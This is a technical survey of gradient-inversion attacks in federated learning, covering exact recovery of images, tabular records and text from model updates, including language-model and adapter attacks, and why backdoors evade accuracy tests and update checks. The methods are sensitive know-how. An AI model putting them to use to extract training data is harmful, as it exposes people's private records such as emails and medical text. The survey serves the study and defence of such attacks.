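Suppose the only input is a patient's age, and the batch holds patients aged 30, 50 and 70. A neuron can fire for only the youngest or only the oldest, but any neuron that fires for the 50-year-old also fires for at least one of the others. In general, a neuron separates inputs with a flat boundary, so it can isolate only the corners of the batch's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every sample.

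Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, worked out how many corners to expect when a batch of n samples, each with d values, comes from a simple distribution. As n grows, the expected number grows no faster than

- n^((d−1)/(d+1)) if the samples spread evenly through a ball,
- (log n)^(d−1) if they spread evenly through a cube,
- (log n)^((d−1)/2) if they follow a normal distribution.

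When each record has two values and the records are drawn from a ball, the exponent is 1/3, so eight times as many records yield only twice as many corners. For any fixed d, the share of the batch that an attacker can isolate tends to zero as the batch grows.

Diana and colleagues use this theorem to explain why such attacks recover a smaller share of larger batches. For images, the more likely reason is that 1,000 randomly placed neurons find only some of the suitable cuts. Such a cut exists for every image in a batch of 100, because 100 points in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, are all corners of their convex hull unless they line up in some special way. The theorem's limit matters much more for tables with few columns. It may also affect images if, as Diana and colleagues suggest, real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

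### Exact recovery without isolated samples

An honest-but-curious server can also recover samples that no neuron isolates. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first attack that does this exactly for whole batches.

Let X be a matrix with one row per sample, and let C be the matrix of the values c, with one row per neuron and one column per sample. The layer's weight gradient is G = CX. Each row of G is a weighted sum of the b samples in the batch, so G has rank at most b, and the server can read the batch size from the rank. A standard decomposition splits G into two factors, L and R, with the same shapes as C and X.

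These factors are generally not C and X. For any invertible b × b matrix Q, (LQ)(Q⁻¹R) also equals G, so the server still has to find the one Q for which LQ = C and Q⁻¹R = X. ReLU makes this possible because each sample leaves about half of the neurons inactive, so about half of the entries in C are exactly 0. With a wrong Q, LQ has hardly any zeros.

The attack looks for Q one column at a time:

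1. Pick b − 1 neurons at random, and take the corresponding rows of L.
2. Find the direction q that gives 0 when multiplied by each of these rows. If one sample left all the chosen neurons inactive, and the other samples did not, q is that sample's column of Q, up to a scaling factor.
3. Compute Lq for all neurons. Keep q if about half of the results are 0, and discard it otherwise.
4. When there are enough candidates, choose the b that fit together best, and use the bias gradients to find their scaling factors.

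For a batch of size b, a random pick succeeds with a probability of roughly b/2^(b−1), or about one in 26,000 for a batch of 20 and one in 18 million for a batch of 30, so the work grows exponentially with batch size. On a fully connected network with 200 neurons per layer, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 99% of batches of 20 exactly, even with ImageNet pictures of 720 × 720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. The success rate on this network fell to 63% at a batch size of 24, while wider networks allowed batches of up to about 25. The server needed neither the labels nor any prior knowledge of what images look like.

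A rough reconstruction can help in choosing neurons, because it indicates which ones a sample probably didn't activate. Starting from a reconstruction made with the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues, SPEAR recovered all ten test batches of 50 samples on a network 400 neurons wide and six of ten batches of 100 on a network 2,000 neurons wide.

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random picks with a search. The attack starts from a random direction q of length 1 and adjusts it step by step to lower the sum of the absolute values in Lq, which favours results with many zeros. It repeats this from a million starting points. On a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, it recovered all 100 batches of size 65, 41% of those of size 100 and none of those of size 150. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of size 150. Both attacks require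 the batch to be smaller than the number of input values, which rules out large batches of records with few columns.

### Subtracting what the server already knows

Once the server has recovered one record, it can subtract that record's contribution from the gradients of all other neurons. In the example, neuron 1 gave the record (3, 5). The server runs this record through its own copy of the model to calculate its contribution to neuron 2's gradient, which is (0.3, 0.5) for the weights and 0.1 for the bias. Subtracting these from (0.7, 2.1) and 0.5 leaves (0.4, 1.6) and 0.4. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives the second record, (1, 4).

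Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi repeat this until no neuron has exactly one unknown sample left. Removing the outer samples turns inner ones into corners, so the convex-hull limit does not stop the attack. Once the server has removed the 70-year-old patient, the 50-year-old is the oldest left, and a neuron can isolate that record.

To calculate a sample's share at other neurons, the server needs the sample's label. It tries each possible label and compares the bias gradient it would produce with the observed one. Suppose the record (3, 5) would give neuron 1 a bias gradient of 0.2 with the label "approved" and −0.3 with the label "refused". The server observed 0.2, so the label is "approved". The match also confirms that the record is real, because no label reproduces the observed value for a blend such as (1.4, 4.2). Without this check, the server could subtract a false record, which would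 corrupt every later step.

The test used an unaltered two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and random weights. The table shows the average share of the batch that the attack recovered from one FedSGD gradient.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
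| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion records) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The main result of 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128 therefore holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for the other six datasets. On ImageNet, the attack handles larger batches than SPEAR++ at the same network width. Results drop sharply at larger batch sizes because the chain of subtractions stops early. In one batch of 256, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 samples, after which no neuron had exactly one unknown sample left. The attack recovers the most unusual samples first, so people whose data differ most from everyone else's are the most exposed.

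### Trap weights

A malicious server can create more neurons that isolate a sample, because clients train whatever model it sends. Boenisch and colleagues alter only the weights of the first fully connected layer. They make a random half of each neuron's weights negative and give the other half the same magnitudes with a positive sign, multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1.

With weights of −1 and 0.9, for example, an input of (0.5, 0.5) gives z = −0.05 and leaves the neuron inactive. The neuron activates only when the second input value is clearly larger than the first. In a layer with thousands of inputs, such trap weights make most neurons activate for very few images.

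On ImageNet, with 1,000 neurons and batches of 100, trap weights raised the share of perfectly recovered images from 21.8% to 45.7%. Larger layers and smaller batches increased the share. The attack also works when all images in a batch have the same label, a case where most gradient matching fails. Its success depends heavily on s. The best value for ImageNet was 0.99, while 0.98 and 0.995 each recovered only about 5% of the images. The server can tune s on a few similar images, or on images recovered from an unaltered model in an earlier round.

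### Sorting a batch into bins

Fowl and colleagues (2022) gave every neuron of a fully connected layer the same weights and a different bias. If the network does not begin with such a layer, the server inserts one.

Suppose the shared weights measure an image's average brightness, and a batch holds images with a brightness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Neuron 1 activates above 0.1, neuron 2 above 0.4 and neuron 3 above 0.7. Only the brightest image activates neuron 3, so dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers the image. The two brightest images activate neuron 2, so its gradients combine theirs. Subtracting neuron 3's gradients from neuron 2's leaves those of the middle image, and subtracting neuron 2's from neuron 1's leaves those of the darkest. The same division then recovers each image. The server can subtract the gradients directly if an image has the same c at every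 neuron it activates, which the server ensures by connecting all the neurons to the next layer with identical weights.

To place the thresholds well, the server needs to know roughly how brightness varies among the client's images. It also needs many neurons. If each of 64 images is equally likely to fall into any of 64 bins, independently of the others, an image has a bin to itself 37% of the time. With 256 bins, this rises to 78%. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites four neurons per sample as the best ratio. Boenisch and colleagues point out that a client could easily notice a layer whose rows are all identical.

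### Magnifying one sample

Wen and colleagues (2022) modify the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, and leave the first layer unchanged. The modified weights enlarge the gradient of one sample and shrink those of the others, so the batch gradient is almost the gradient of a single image. The server then reconstructs that image by gradient matching.

This attack recovers one sample per batch, and only approximately. When Gong and colleagues ran it on five image datasets, the reconstructions had a PSNR of 12 to 13 dB. According to Boenisch and colleagues, the attack also needs many updates from the same client, and a server that picks clients from millions of phones may never get them.

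### Choosing how many samples each neuron sees

A neuron that fires for two or three samples is also useful. Once the server has recovered all but one of them, it can find the last by subtraction and use it in later subtractions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi therefore alter the first-layer biases to control how many samples activate each neuron.

The right mixture comes from Luby transform codes, which a receiver decodes by the same kind of successive subtraction. In the basic version, for a batch of B samples, a share 1/B of the neurons should fire for exactly one sample and a share 1/(i(i − 1)) for i samples, where i is at least 2. Half of the neurons then fire for two samples, a sixth for three and a twelfth for four. The attack uses a modified version, the robust soliton distribution, which adds neurons that fire for one or a few samples and some that fire for many, so that the chain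 is less likely to run out of neurons with one unknown sample.

To make a neuron fire for 3 of 300 samples, the server sets the neuron's threshold at a level that 1% of inputs should exceed. In one variant of the attack, the server estimates this level by assuming pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, it measures the level on one batch of similar data.

The variant that uses no data recovered 98% of an ImageNet batch of 300 in a single round and 59% of a batch of 600. It recovered only 11% of a batch of 300 motion records, probably because the values in those records are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variant that uses a batch of similar data recovered all 512 motion records in a batch.

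Their comparison with trap weights is less informative because they set s to 0.99 for all eight datasets. Boenisch and colleagues had found that this value recovers nothing on CIFAR-10, where 0.95 works best.

### Certified recovery of tabular records

A server that can attack the same client repeatedly can refine its thresholds over several rounds. In the 2025 attack by Diana and colleagues, the server does this by changing only the first layer's biases between rounds. If two neighbouring thresholds give the same ratio, no record lies between them. If the ratios differ, the server divides that slice further in the next round. It also gives the second layer very large biases, which make the model's predictions almost the same for every input and keep each record's c constant from round to round.

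With 1,000 neurons and 4,096 motion records, the attack recovered 71% of the records after 10 rounds and practically all of them after 50. Trap weights recovered 2% in 50 rounds. The attack requires the client to compute its gradient on the same full dataset in every round. A hospital might do this, but a phone that takes part once cannot.

The server stops dividing when a slice is narrower than a preset width. If two records are closer together than this width, the server treats their blend as a single record. A person can usually recognise a blend of two photographs, but a blend of two rows of numbers looks like any other row. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a test for whether a slice holds a single record.

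For each slice, the server calculates a vector by subtracting the gradient at one boundary of the slice from the gradient at the other. The vector is the sum of the records in the slice, each multiplied by a factor that depends on its loss. In every round the server draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes these factors. If a slice holds only the record (3, 5), and its factor is 0.2 in one round and 0.3 in the next, the vectors are (0.6, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.5), which point in the same direction.

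If the slice also holds (1, 4), with factors of 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in the second, the vectors are (1.0, 2.6) and (1.0, 1.9). Their directions differ, so the server knows that the slice holds more than one record. In the second round, the server places new thresholds inside the slice. If the first-round vector is a weighted sum of the vectors from the new, smaller slices, each non-empty smaller slice holds exactly one record. The proof requires that no record in the original slice is a weighted sum of the others.

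The server changes weights and biases but adds no layers. On 2,048 records from a US census survey, with 1,000 neurons in the first layer, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds with no false ones. It also recovered the values the model was learning to predict. The 2025 attack needed 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it the smallest distance between records. After four rounds it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

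### Networks that begin with convolutions

Most image classifiers begin with convolutions, which slide small filters over the picture, and any fully connected layer comes near the end. The weight-to-bias ratio then gives that layer's input, which is a list of features rather than the picture.

Dimitrov and colleagues recovered such features almost exactly from VGG16, a convolutional classifier, with batches of 16 ImageNet photographs. The pictures reconstructed from these features were still approximate, with a perceptual difference (LPIPS) of 0.36, compared with 0.56 for gradient matching alone.

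A malicious server can instead turn the convolutions into filters that pass the picture through unchanged, as Boenisch and colleagues did. But pooling layers still reduce the resolution by merging neighbouring values. Clients also often rescale pixels to a mean of 0, and ReLU then deletes the negative values.

Gong and colleagues designed ARES to overcome the information lost to ReLU without adding layers. The server fills the first convolution with random filters, so that each output combines several pixels, and makes the later convolutions pass their input on. It then gives the fully connected layer identical weights and staggered biases, as Fowl and colleagues did, which lets it recover each image's features h.

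ReLU has set many of these features to zero, which may leave fewer equations than pixels. The server makes up for this with the fact that photographs compress well. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files use, describes a typical photograph with a few large coefficients and many that are nearly zero. With x = Ψα, where α lists the coefficients and Ψ turns them into pixels, the server looks for the α that minimises

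‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(WΨα + b)‖₂.

The first term favours descriptions with few coefficients, and the second requires the descriptions to reproduce the features. W and b are the weights and biases of the random filters, and μ is a constant that approximates the effect of ReLU.

On a four-layer convolutional network, the average PSNR of reconstructed ImageNet images was 105 dB with batches of 32 and 42 dB with batches of 256. An adapted version of Fowl and colleagues' attack reached 17 and 15 dB, respectively. The average for large batches may combine nearly perfect reconstructions with failures, because more images share a bin in larger batches.

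The theoretical guarantee is weaker than Gong and colleagues state. They convert a mean squared error of at most 0.25 into a PSNR of at least 54 dB, which is correct only if pixel values run up to 255. Their analysis rescales inputs to a variance of 1, and an error of 0.25 is large on that scale. For pixels between 0 and 1, the same error gives a PSNR of only 6 dB.

### Updates from several local steps

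Most of these attacks assume FedSGD, but the ratio of a neuron's weight gradient to its bias gradient can also give a sample exactly after the several local steps of FedAvg. If a neuron fires only for the sample x in every local step, its bias gradients c_t sum to Σ c_t and its weight gradients sum to x · Σ c_t, so division still gives x. But each step also moves the neuron's activation boundary, so another sample may start to activate it.

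Boenisch and colleagues tested trap weights on a fully connected network, with clients that each held 50 CIFAR-10 pictures in five mini-batches. They recovered 58% of the pictures after one pass through the data and 62% after five. On a convolutional network, the attack stopped working because training changed the filters meant to pass the picture through. For ImageNet pictures, the distance between original and reconstruction rose from 0.001 after one pass to 139 after two.

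SPEAR++ also worked on some FedAvg updates. On the network 4,000 neurons wide, Bakarsky and colleagues recovered 92% of batches of 150 after 75 local steps, although they lowered their threshold for success from a PSNR of 90 dB to 25 dB. They used a low learning rate of 0.01, which probably kept the model close to its starting point, so the sum of the gradients had nearly the same structure as a single gradient. They report no results for higher rates.

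Diana and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a malicious server could exploit this by telling clients to use an extremely low learning rate, but they left open the case of training on several mini-batches. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi have not yet extended their chain of subtractions to FedAvg or to networks that begin with convolutions. Fully connected networks are common for tabular data, so an organisation that trains one on its records and returns single gradients is far more exposed to exact recovery than a phone that trains an image classifier with FedAvg.

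## Recovering text from language-model updates

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2). The model's first layer, the embedding, is a table with one row of numbers per token, and the model replaces each token it reads with that token's row.

Gradient matching, the method behind most image attacks, is poorly suited to text because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a guessed pixel slightly brighter, but a point between two rows of the embedding table corresponds to no token. The vocabulary is finite, however, so an attacker can check every token against the client's gradient. The most successful attacks on text rely on such checks.

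### Which tokens occurred

The simplest way for an attacker to check which tokens a client's text contains is to look at the gradient of the embedding table. Let e_i be the row that the model looks up at position i. The gradient for the row of token v is the sum of ∂L/∂e_i over all positions i where v appears, so it is exactly zero if the text does not contain v. For the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the rows for "the", "cat", "sat" and "on" have non-zero gradients. The row for "mat" does not, because a model trained to predict the next token never takes the last one as input. Bonawitz and colleagues described this leak in 2016. It gives the attacker a bag of tokens, without their order.

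A second table, at the model's output, also has one row per token and can hide this pattern. The model multiplies each row by its hidden state h, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, to score each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. At each position, the gradient for the output row of token v is (p_v − 1) · h if v is the correct next token and p_v · h otherwise, where p_v is the probability the model gives to v. Since no probability is exactly zero, every output row has a non-zero gradient.

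Models with untied embeddings, such as the Pythia family, keep the input and output tables separate, so the attacker can read the tokens from the input table's gradient. Models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, use one table for both purposes, so the rows for unused tokens no longer have zero gradients. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) found 866 of the 921 tokens in the clients' text on an untied Pythia model, with no false ones. On GPT-2 they found 875 of 906, but they had to keep the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients, so only 21% of their candidates were correct. They add that the small models clients are most likely to train usually have tied embeddings.

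### Early attacks on text

*TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient matching to language models by giving extra weight to the layers nearest the input. It recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens on CoLA, a collection of short English sentences. *Decepticons* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) reported that this kind of search works for short texts but quickly gets stuck in local minima.

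LAMP, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2022, alternates between continuous optimisation of embeddings and reordering the resulting words, using a language model to score how fluent each ordering is. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced FILM, which builds sentences from the bag of tokens by beam search, extending several partial sentences one token at a time and keeping only the most promising at each step. The model under attack ranks the partial sentences, using general language patterns it has learned or training text it has memorised. FILM recovers single sentences from batches of up to 128, not the whole batch.

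These attacks did badly on GPT-2 when the batch held more than one sentence. Later tests scored them with ROUGE-1, which measures how many of the original words the reconstruction contains, on a scale from 0 to 100. On CoLA, LAMP scored 73 for a single sentence and 9 for a batch of eight. TAG scored 7 and 5 respectively, although it had scored 79 for single sentences on BERT, a model that processes text in both directions.

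### The span test

Those tests come from *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the first attack that recovers whole batches of text exactly. The attack assumes an honest-but-curious server and does not use the gradient of the embedding table.

The attack examines the first self-attention layer, where the model combines information from different tokens. The layer begins by multiplying the token embeddings by weight matrices. Let W be one of these matrices and Z the matrix of embeddings, with one row for each of the b tokens in the batch. Each row has d values, where d is the model's hidden dimension. The layer computes Q = ZW, and the gradient for W is

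∂L/∂W = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q.

SPEAR exploits the same structure in fully connected layers. Every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the client's token embeddings. The gradient's span is the set of all weighted sums of these columns. If b is smaller than d, the span normally contains the client's embeddings but does not fill the d-dimensional space, and the embedding of any other token almost certainly lies outside it.

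Suppose d is 3 and the client's two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). These define a plane in which each vector's third value is the sum of its first two. The server sees only the gradient's columns, say (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 0), but these define the same plane. The candidate (1, 0, 1) lies in the plane and passes, while (1, 1, 0) fails because 1 + 1 is not 0.

The server runs this test on every token in the vocabulary at every possible position. GPT-2 adds a position-dependent vector to each embedding, so passing the test also identifies the token's position. The server then builds sentences one token at a time, keeping only the versions that pass the span test on the second attention layer's gradient. This works in decoder models such as GPT-2 because the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. For a batch of 32 sentences with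 391 tokens, the first test left fewer than 300 candidates for the opening token, and the second left only the 32 correct ones.

The method works less well on BERT, where every position depends on the whole sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences. The number of combinations grows rapidly. Petrov and colleagues stopped at ten million, and ROUGE-1 for batches of eight CoLA sentences was 68, compared with 100 on GPT-2.

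### The hidden-dimension limit

The test stops working once the number of tokens in the batch roughly reaches the hidden dimension. If the client in the example also has a token with the embedding (1, 1, 0), the three embeddings span the three-dimensional space. Every candidate then passes, so the test no longer separates the client's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary.

Petrov and colleagues tested their attack on sentences from film reviews. With GPT-2, whose hidden dimension is 768, it scored 98 at a batch size of 32, 3 at 64 and 0 at 128. With LLaMa-2 7B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, it still scored 99.7 at 128. Larger models are therefore more exposed to this attack, although each batch of 128 took more than two hours.

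Several local steps protect text less than they protect images. If the embedding table stays fixed, the embeddings entering the first attention layer stay the same throughout local training. Each step adds a weighted sum of them to that layer's weights, and the net change lies in their span. This is only approximately true for the second layer, so the learning rate matters. With ten passes over 16 sentences in mini-batches of four, ROUGE-1 was 95 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 84 at 0.0005.

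### Approximate recovery of long texts

Long texts reach the limit quickly. Sixteen 512-token reviews contain 8,192 tokens, twice the hidden dimension of the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a ranking and makes the final decision by comparing whole sentences.

Their attack, also by an honest-but-curious server, has three stages. It first ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradient of each attention head, one of several parallel parts of a layer that each have their own weights. It then uses beam search to build many candidate sentences from the best tokens, guided by the second layer's gradient and the fluency of the text. Finally, it computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set of candidates whose weighted gradients add up to the observed one. It picks the candidate that matches best, recalculates the weights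 of all candidates picked so far, subtracts their weighted gradients from the observed gradient, and matches the next candidate against the remainder. It stops when it has as many sentences as the batch or when the remainder is close to zero.

For batches of 16 IMDB film reviews on GPT-J, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER scored 31.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the original and the reconstruction share in the same order. The difference was much smaller for short CoLA sentences (89.7 against 84.8). Li and Li ran their own version of DAGER, which may have been weaker than the original. Petrov and colleagues had reported a perfect score for 16 CoLA sentences on LLaMa-2, which has the same hidden dimension as GPT-J.

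SOMP's output is often close to the original but not exact. For example, the attack returned "really bad!!!" for a review that called a film "really, really bad!". An error of that size would make a recovered phone number useless.

### A client that reads other clients' text

The attacks described so far assume a server that sees one client's gradient. A participating client sees only the combined result, which mixes the text of everyone in the round and so is much more likely to exceed the hidden-dimension limit. Shrikanth and colleagues showed that an honest-but-curious client can still recover other clients' sentences exactly.

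The client receives the global model before and after a round. Dividing the change by the learning rate gives the average gradient, which this formula calls G, and the client then removes its own gradient G_own:

R = (cG − G_own) / (c − 1).

Here c is the number of clients and R is the average gradient of the clients other than the attacker. If the learning rate is 0.01 and a parameter falls from 0.50 to 0.47, the average gradient is 3. With c = 5, the gradients total 15. If the attacker's own gradient was 7, the other four add up to 8, so R = 2.

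The attack then repeats a cycle of three steps on R:

1. **Propose.** The attacker collects the bag of tokens and builds sentences from it by beam search.
2. **Verify.** It checks each proposed sentence against R.
3. **Subtract.** It removes the contributions of the sentences it has confirmed and returns to the first step with what is left.

In the first step, the attacker uses the gradient of the output table to infer which token follows which text. By the formula above, the negative gradient for the output row of "diabetes" contains the hidden state of every text that "diabetes" followed. If a client's sentence was "The patient has diabetes", the attacker can run "The patient has" through the model to get the same hidden state the client did, and see that it points in a similar direction to the negative gradient for that row. The attack combines this signal with the model's estimate of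 how likely the word is. It recovered nothing without the gradient signal, and about half as many sentences without the model's estimate.

A sentence contributes to every part of R at the same scale, so the attacker can verify a proposed sentence by comparing its gradient with R. If R averages 100 sentences equally, each contributes a hundredth of its own gradient. Suppose the proposed sentence would produce the gradient (2, 4) in the embedding row for "patient", which no other sentence contains. If R holds (0.02, 0.04) there, the two match at a scale of 0.01. The row for "the" will probably not match at any scale, because other sentences also contain "the". The attacker accepts a sentence only if at least three of its tokens match at nearly the same scale and one of them is near the end. The last condition keeps the attacker from accepting just the beginning of a longer sentence.

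Each match must also hold for a second quantity, which the attacker calculates from the first feed-forward layer, a fully connected part of the model's first block. In Pythia and GPT-J, this layer takes each token's embedding directly as input, so the attacker can compute the input for every token in the bag. The attacker then solves a system of linear equations for each token's share of the layer's gradient. The system has a unique solution only if there are no more distinct tokens than neurons in the layer. This limit is looser than DAGER's because repeated tokens count only once and the layer has more neurons than the model has hidden dimensions.

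The third step resembles the successive subtraction that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used on batches of images. In one test, four clients each held 32 film-review sentences, cut to 16 tokens. The first pass confirmed 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes found another 49.

Overall, Shrikanth and colleagues report exactly recovering up to 80.2% of the clients' sentences from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. They also report 100% precision, meaning every sentence the attack returned was one a client had used. Recovery was sometimes higher with fewer tokens, and the attack found little with far more. The table gives results for a Pythia model with a hidden dimension of 768 and sentences of 16 tokens.

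| Sentences in the average | Tokens relative to the hidden dimension | Film reviews | Enron emails | Medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 times | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| 512 | 10.7 times | 8% | 9% | 15% |

The recovered Enron emails included names, phone numbers and a home address. DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no sentence exactly in these tests, even below the hidden-dimension limit. This is partly because DAGER cannot recover a sentence's last token, and the scoring counted a sentence missing only that token as a failure.

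### How far the client attack carries

Shrikanth and colleagues call their training rule FedAvg, but in their threat model each client returns a single raw gradient, which is FedSGD. They tried 20 combinations of learning rates and numbers of local steps and found no change in recovery. This is surprising because later steps produce gradients at models the attacker never sees, and verification tolerates only a small mismatch. Perhaps the local steps hardly moved the model, as with SPEAR++ at a low learning rate. The result does not show that the attack would still work after long local training that changes the model substantially.

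The attack also depends on the server's training rule. It recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales updates so that parameters with large and small gradients change by similar amounts. An attacker who accounted for the rescaling might do better. Adding random noise to the gradients, the main technique in differential privacy, also reduced recovery to zero at every noise level tested.

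The method was designed for models in which attention and the feed-forward layer run in parallel, like Pythia and GPT-J. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the feed-forward layer comes after attention, so its input depends on the surrounding tokens and the second check no longer works. A reduced version without this check recovered 38 sentences on GPT-2 across all tests but returned 19 false ones, a precision of 67%. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32 film-review sentences.

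Precision also fell on longer texts, to 80% at 64 tokens and 67% at 96. Recovery was complete for emails cut to between 16 and 48 tokens but dropped sharply at 96. Recovery depended mostly on the total number of sentences, however many clients they came from, so the most exposed federations are small ones whose members train on a few short texts at a time. Secure aggregation does not protect them, because the attacker needs only the average that every client receives.

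### Updates limited to adapters

The attack also assumes full fine-tuning, in which clients train every parameter, including the embedding table. Clients with large models often freeze the original model and train small added parts, called adapters, which greatly reduces what they send. With LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the client leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, the client trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The embedding table stays frozen, so the client sends no embedding gradient for the attacker to use.

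An attacker can still apply the span test to the thin matrix that receives the tokens. That matrix's gradient has rank at most r, so the test works only if the batch holds fewer than r tokens. Petrov and colleagues reached ROUGE scores of about 95 on a LLaMa model with r = 256 and four sentences per batch. But *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) reports that r is usually between 1 and 64. In its tests, DAGER's reconstructions became much worse when r was below 16, the number of tokens in a single sentence.

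Another kind of adapter, the bottleneck adapter, shrinks the hidden state, applies an activation function and enlarges it again. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an honest-but-curious server on models with these adapters after the embedding and between later layers. The weight-to-bias ratio of each neuron in the first adapter gives a blend of the clients' token embeddings, and a span test on these blends yields the bag of tokens. The server then builds sentences from these tokens, discards ungrammatical or meaningless ones and tests the rest against the next adapter.

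On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack perfectly recovered batches of up to 128 short sentences. On GPT-2 Large it did the same for CoLA, but for two sets of film reviews it worked at a batch size of 32 and failed completely at 64. The size of the adapter explains this better than left-to-right attention, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a possible reason, because Qwen also has left-to-right attention. Adapter size also fits their proof that the attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than the adapter's bottleneck has neurons. The main tests used a bottleneck half the size of the hidden dimension, and smaller bottlenecks leaked less.

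Their comparison with DAGER is unreliable. The DAGER scores they list for BERT are identical to those Petrov and colleagues published for full fine-tuning, so these scores cannot show how DAGER performs on adapters. They say their attack does not directly apply to other methods such as LoRA.

A malicious server can get around LoRA's low rank r by altering the model it sends out. In MineGrad, the server gives each text position a very large value in two embedding coordinates reserved for that position. It sets the frozen layers so that tokens pass through unchanged, and chooses one of the two LoRA matrices so that each column of the other responds to a single position. Each column's gradient is still a sum over all tokens, but the token at the chosen position outweighs the rest, so the server can recover it. Each LoRA matrix reveals r tokens, and the server covers longer text by assigning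 different positions to different layers. With r = 4, four layers are enough to recover a 16-token sentence.

Sami and colleagues recovered single sentences almost perfectly from three of the four models they tested. In larger batches, tokens at the same position in different sentences blend, and the server must search the vocabulary for tokens that could have produced the blend. They recovered about 98 to 100% of the tokens from batches of eight sentences and 42 to 52% from batches of 64.

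The attack also recovered small pictures from an image classifier. Guo and colleagues attacked image models that clients fine-tune in a similarly efficient way, and they also recovered low-resolution pictures but not high-resolution ones.

The altered model is useless for its real task because its last layer gives nearly all the probability to one class regardless of the input. Sami and colleagues argue that users may not notice because training runs in the background, and that the server needs only one round. A client that tested the model on a few labelled examples before training would probably notice.

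## Why these attacks are harder to detect than data poisoning

### What each attack leaves behind

Data poisoning that makes the global model less accurate is the easiest of these attacks to notice. If accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images falls from 91% to 85%, the model gets 600 more images wrong. Such a test reveals that something has gone wrong, but it does not identify the client responsible, and it requires clean, representative data, which a federated server may not have.

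A backdoor barely changes a model's test accuracy. The number of green cars in CIFAR-10's training images suggests that a test set of 10,000 would contain about six. A model that labels all six as birds loses 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. If the trigger is a pixel pattern that no test image contains, the test cannot reveal the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that the usual quality metrics measure how well a model has learned its main task, but not what else it has learned. Earlier poisoning attacks aimed to change the model's output on many inputs or stop training from converging. A backdoor attacker wants the model to converge and perform its main task well, because a model that performs badly is unlikely to be deployed.

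Gradient inversion by an honest-but-curious server leaves no trace in the training process. The server receives the usual updates and can analyse a copy months later on its own computers. A malicious server that alters the model does leave evidence, which the clients who receive that model can find.

| Attack | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Updates from clients | Model that clients receive |
|---|---|---|---|
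| Data poisoning that lowers accuracy | Falls | Differ from honest ones, sometimes only slightly | Less accurate |
| Backdoor | Almost unchanged | Differ from honest ones, unless the attacker disguises them | Contains the backdoor |
| Gradient inversion, honest-but-curious server | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gradient inversion, malicious server | May fall sharply | Reveal more of the data than usual | Has altered weights, biases or layers |

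### Honest updates that look suspicious

Test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, so the server could look for unusual updates instead. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates. Even without it, the server has trouble telling a malicious update from an honest one that comes from unusual data.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried several such checks in 2018, including one that rejects clients whose local models do badly on test data. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, starting from a global model that was already 91% accurate, which should have made honest local models fairly similar. But the clients held very uneven shares of the classes and trained at a high learning rate, and 28 of the 100 returned a model with 10% accuracy at least once, no better than guessing among ten classes. Rejecting all of them would have made the global model worse.

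Another check compares the directions of the updates. Honest updates were almost at right angles to each other, and the malicious update was almost at right angles to them too, because scaling an update doesn't change its direction. Comparing each local model with the global model worked better, since scaling does change the angle between them.

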